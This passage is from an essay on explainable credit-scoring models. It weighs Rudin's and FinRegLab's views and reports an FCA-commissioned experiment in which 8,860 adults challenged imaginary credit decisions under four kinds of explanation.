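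Zhong and colleagues, including Rudin, raise a further objection in later work. They worry that companies will keep using black boxes with unfaithful explanations to protect their investment, because faithful explanations make a model easier to copy. This objection concerns lenders' incentives. A law requiring readable models would remove the option of a black box, but it would not remove the problem of gaming.

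FinRegLab is more open to post-hoc methods, which might let lenders keep the accuracy of complex models and still meet their legal duties. But it warns that these methods compress information, and that the choice of comparison group can matter as much as the choice of method. The example of the stricter lender shows that the choice of comparison group matters for scorecards too, so the compression is the stronger reason to prefer a readable model. An auditor with a scorecard and an applicant's file can recalculate the score exactly, without a separate program whose output the lender could manipulate.

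### Whether people can use the explanations

Rudin's case depends on people being better able to challenge a model when they can see how it works. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in *Credit where credit is due*. They showed 8,860 British adults five imaginary credit card applications, asked them to accept or challenge each decision, and paid them for correct answers.

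The model was a small decision tree, trained on real credit files to predict whether a person would miss a payment in the next 12 months. Two of the five decisions were correct, one an approval and the other a refusal. The other three were wrongful refusals:

- The lender's data included a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
- The model refused an applicant because of one real debt collection record, ignoring an income of £180,000 and low use of credit.
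- The model failed to consider an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the model, with averages for past applicants and the source of each figure. The second listed only the features the model had used, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt. The third combined elements of these two, and the fourth added the exact rule. In an example from *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the lender accepts an application if there are no recent debt collection accounts or late payments, which the rule expresses as both numbers being below 0.5.

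| Percentage of participants who | All the data | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted the false record | 92 | 94 | 95 | 93 |
| Challenged the reliance on one feature | 77 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
| Challenged the failure to consider income | 51 | 40 | 36 | 31 |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72 | 78 | 76 | 76 |

Across all five decisions, participants who saw all the data were right 82% of the time, compared with 75% for those who saw the combined explanation with the rule, which covered only the features the model had used. The exact rule was harmful mostly where the model's logic was bad. Adding it to the combined explanation reduced the share of participants who challenged the model's reliance on one feature from 71% to 59%.

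Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether it is a good rule. They also suggest that mistakes in the data are easier to spot when there is less to read. The experiment was not designed to test either idea.

The explanations that described the features worked well for telling people why a decision was made. Between 83% and 85% of the participants who saw them could identify the most important feature, compared with 67% of those who saw only the data. Every version worked for correcting errors, because participants could compare the lender's data with the applicant's true details. An American refusal letter that named only the factor would not allow that comparison.

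The explanation that included the exact rule was the worst for checking the model. This matters for poisoning because a poisoned model also applies a bad rule, and its explanations are faithful to that rule. An applicant who sees the rule may be more inclined to accept it.

Despite these figures, listing all the favourable data may have made people readier to object without making them better judges. Three of the four refusals were wrong, so participants who tended to challenge refusals had an advantage. Few of them would have challenged the only correct refusal, because that applicant had four debt collection accounts and was using 96% of their credit limit. The researchers also used their own simplified predictions to decide which refusals were wrong, and a real lender might reasonably refuse a high earner with a recent debt collection account.

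The experiment also does not directly test Rudin's proposal. Every version described the same readable model, so no participant received an unfaithful explanation of a black box. The participants were members of the public judging a few imaginary cases, whereas a supervisor can apply a rule to thousands of real files and count the mistakes.

The participants' opinions were a poor guide to which explanation worked best. Those who saw the exact rule were the least able to recognise a bad decision, yet 78% of them thought they had enough information, compared with 62% of those who saw all the data. A lender that asked its customers which letter they found sufficient would have chosen the one giving the exact rule.
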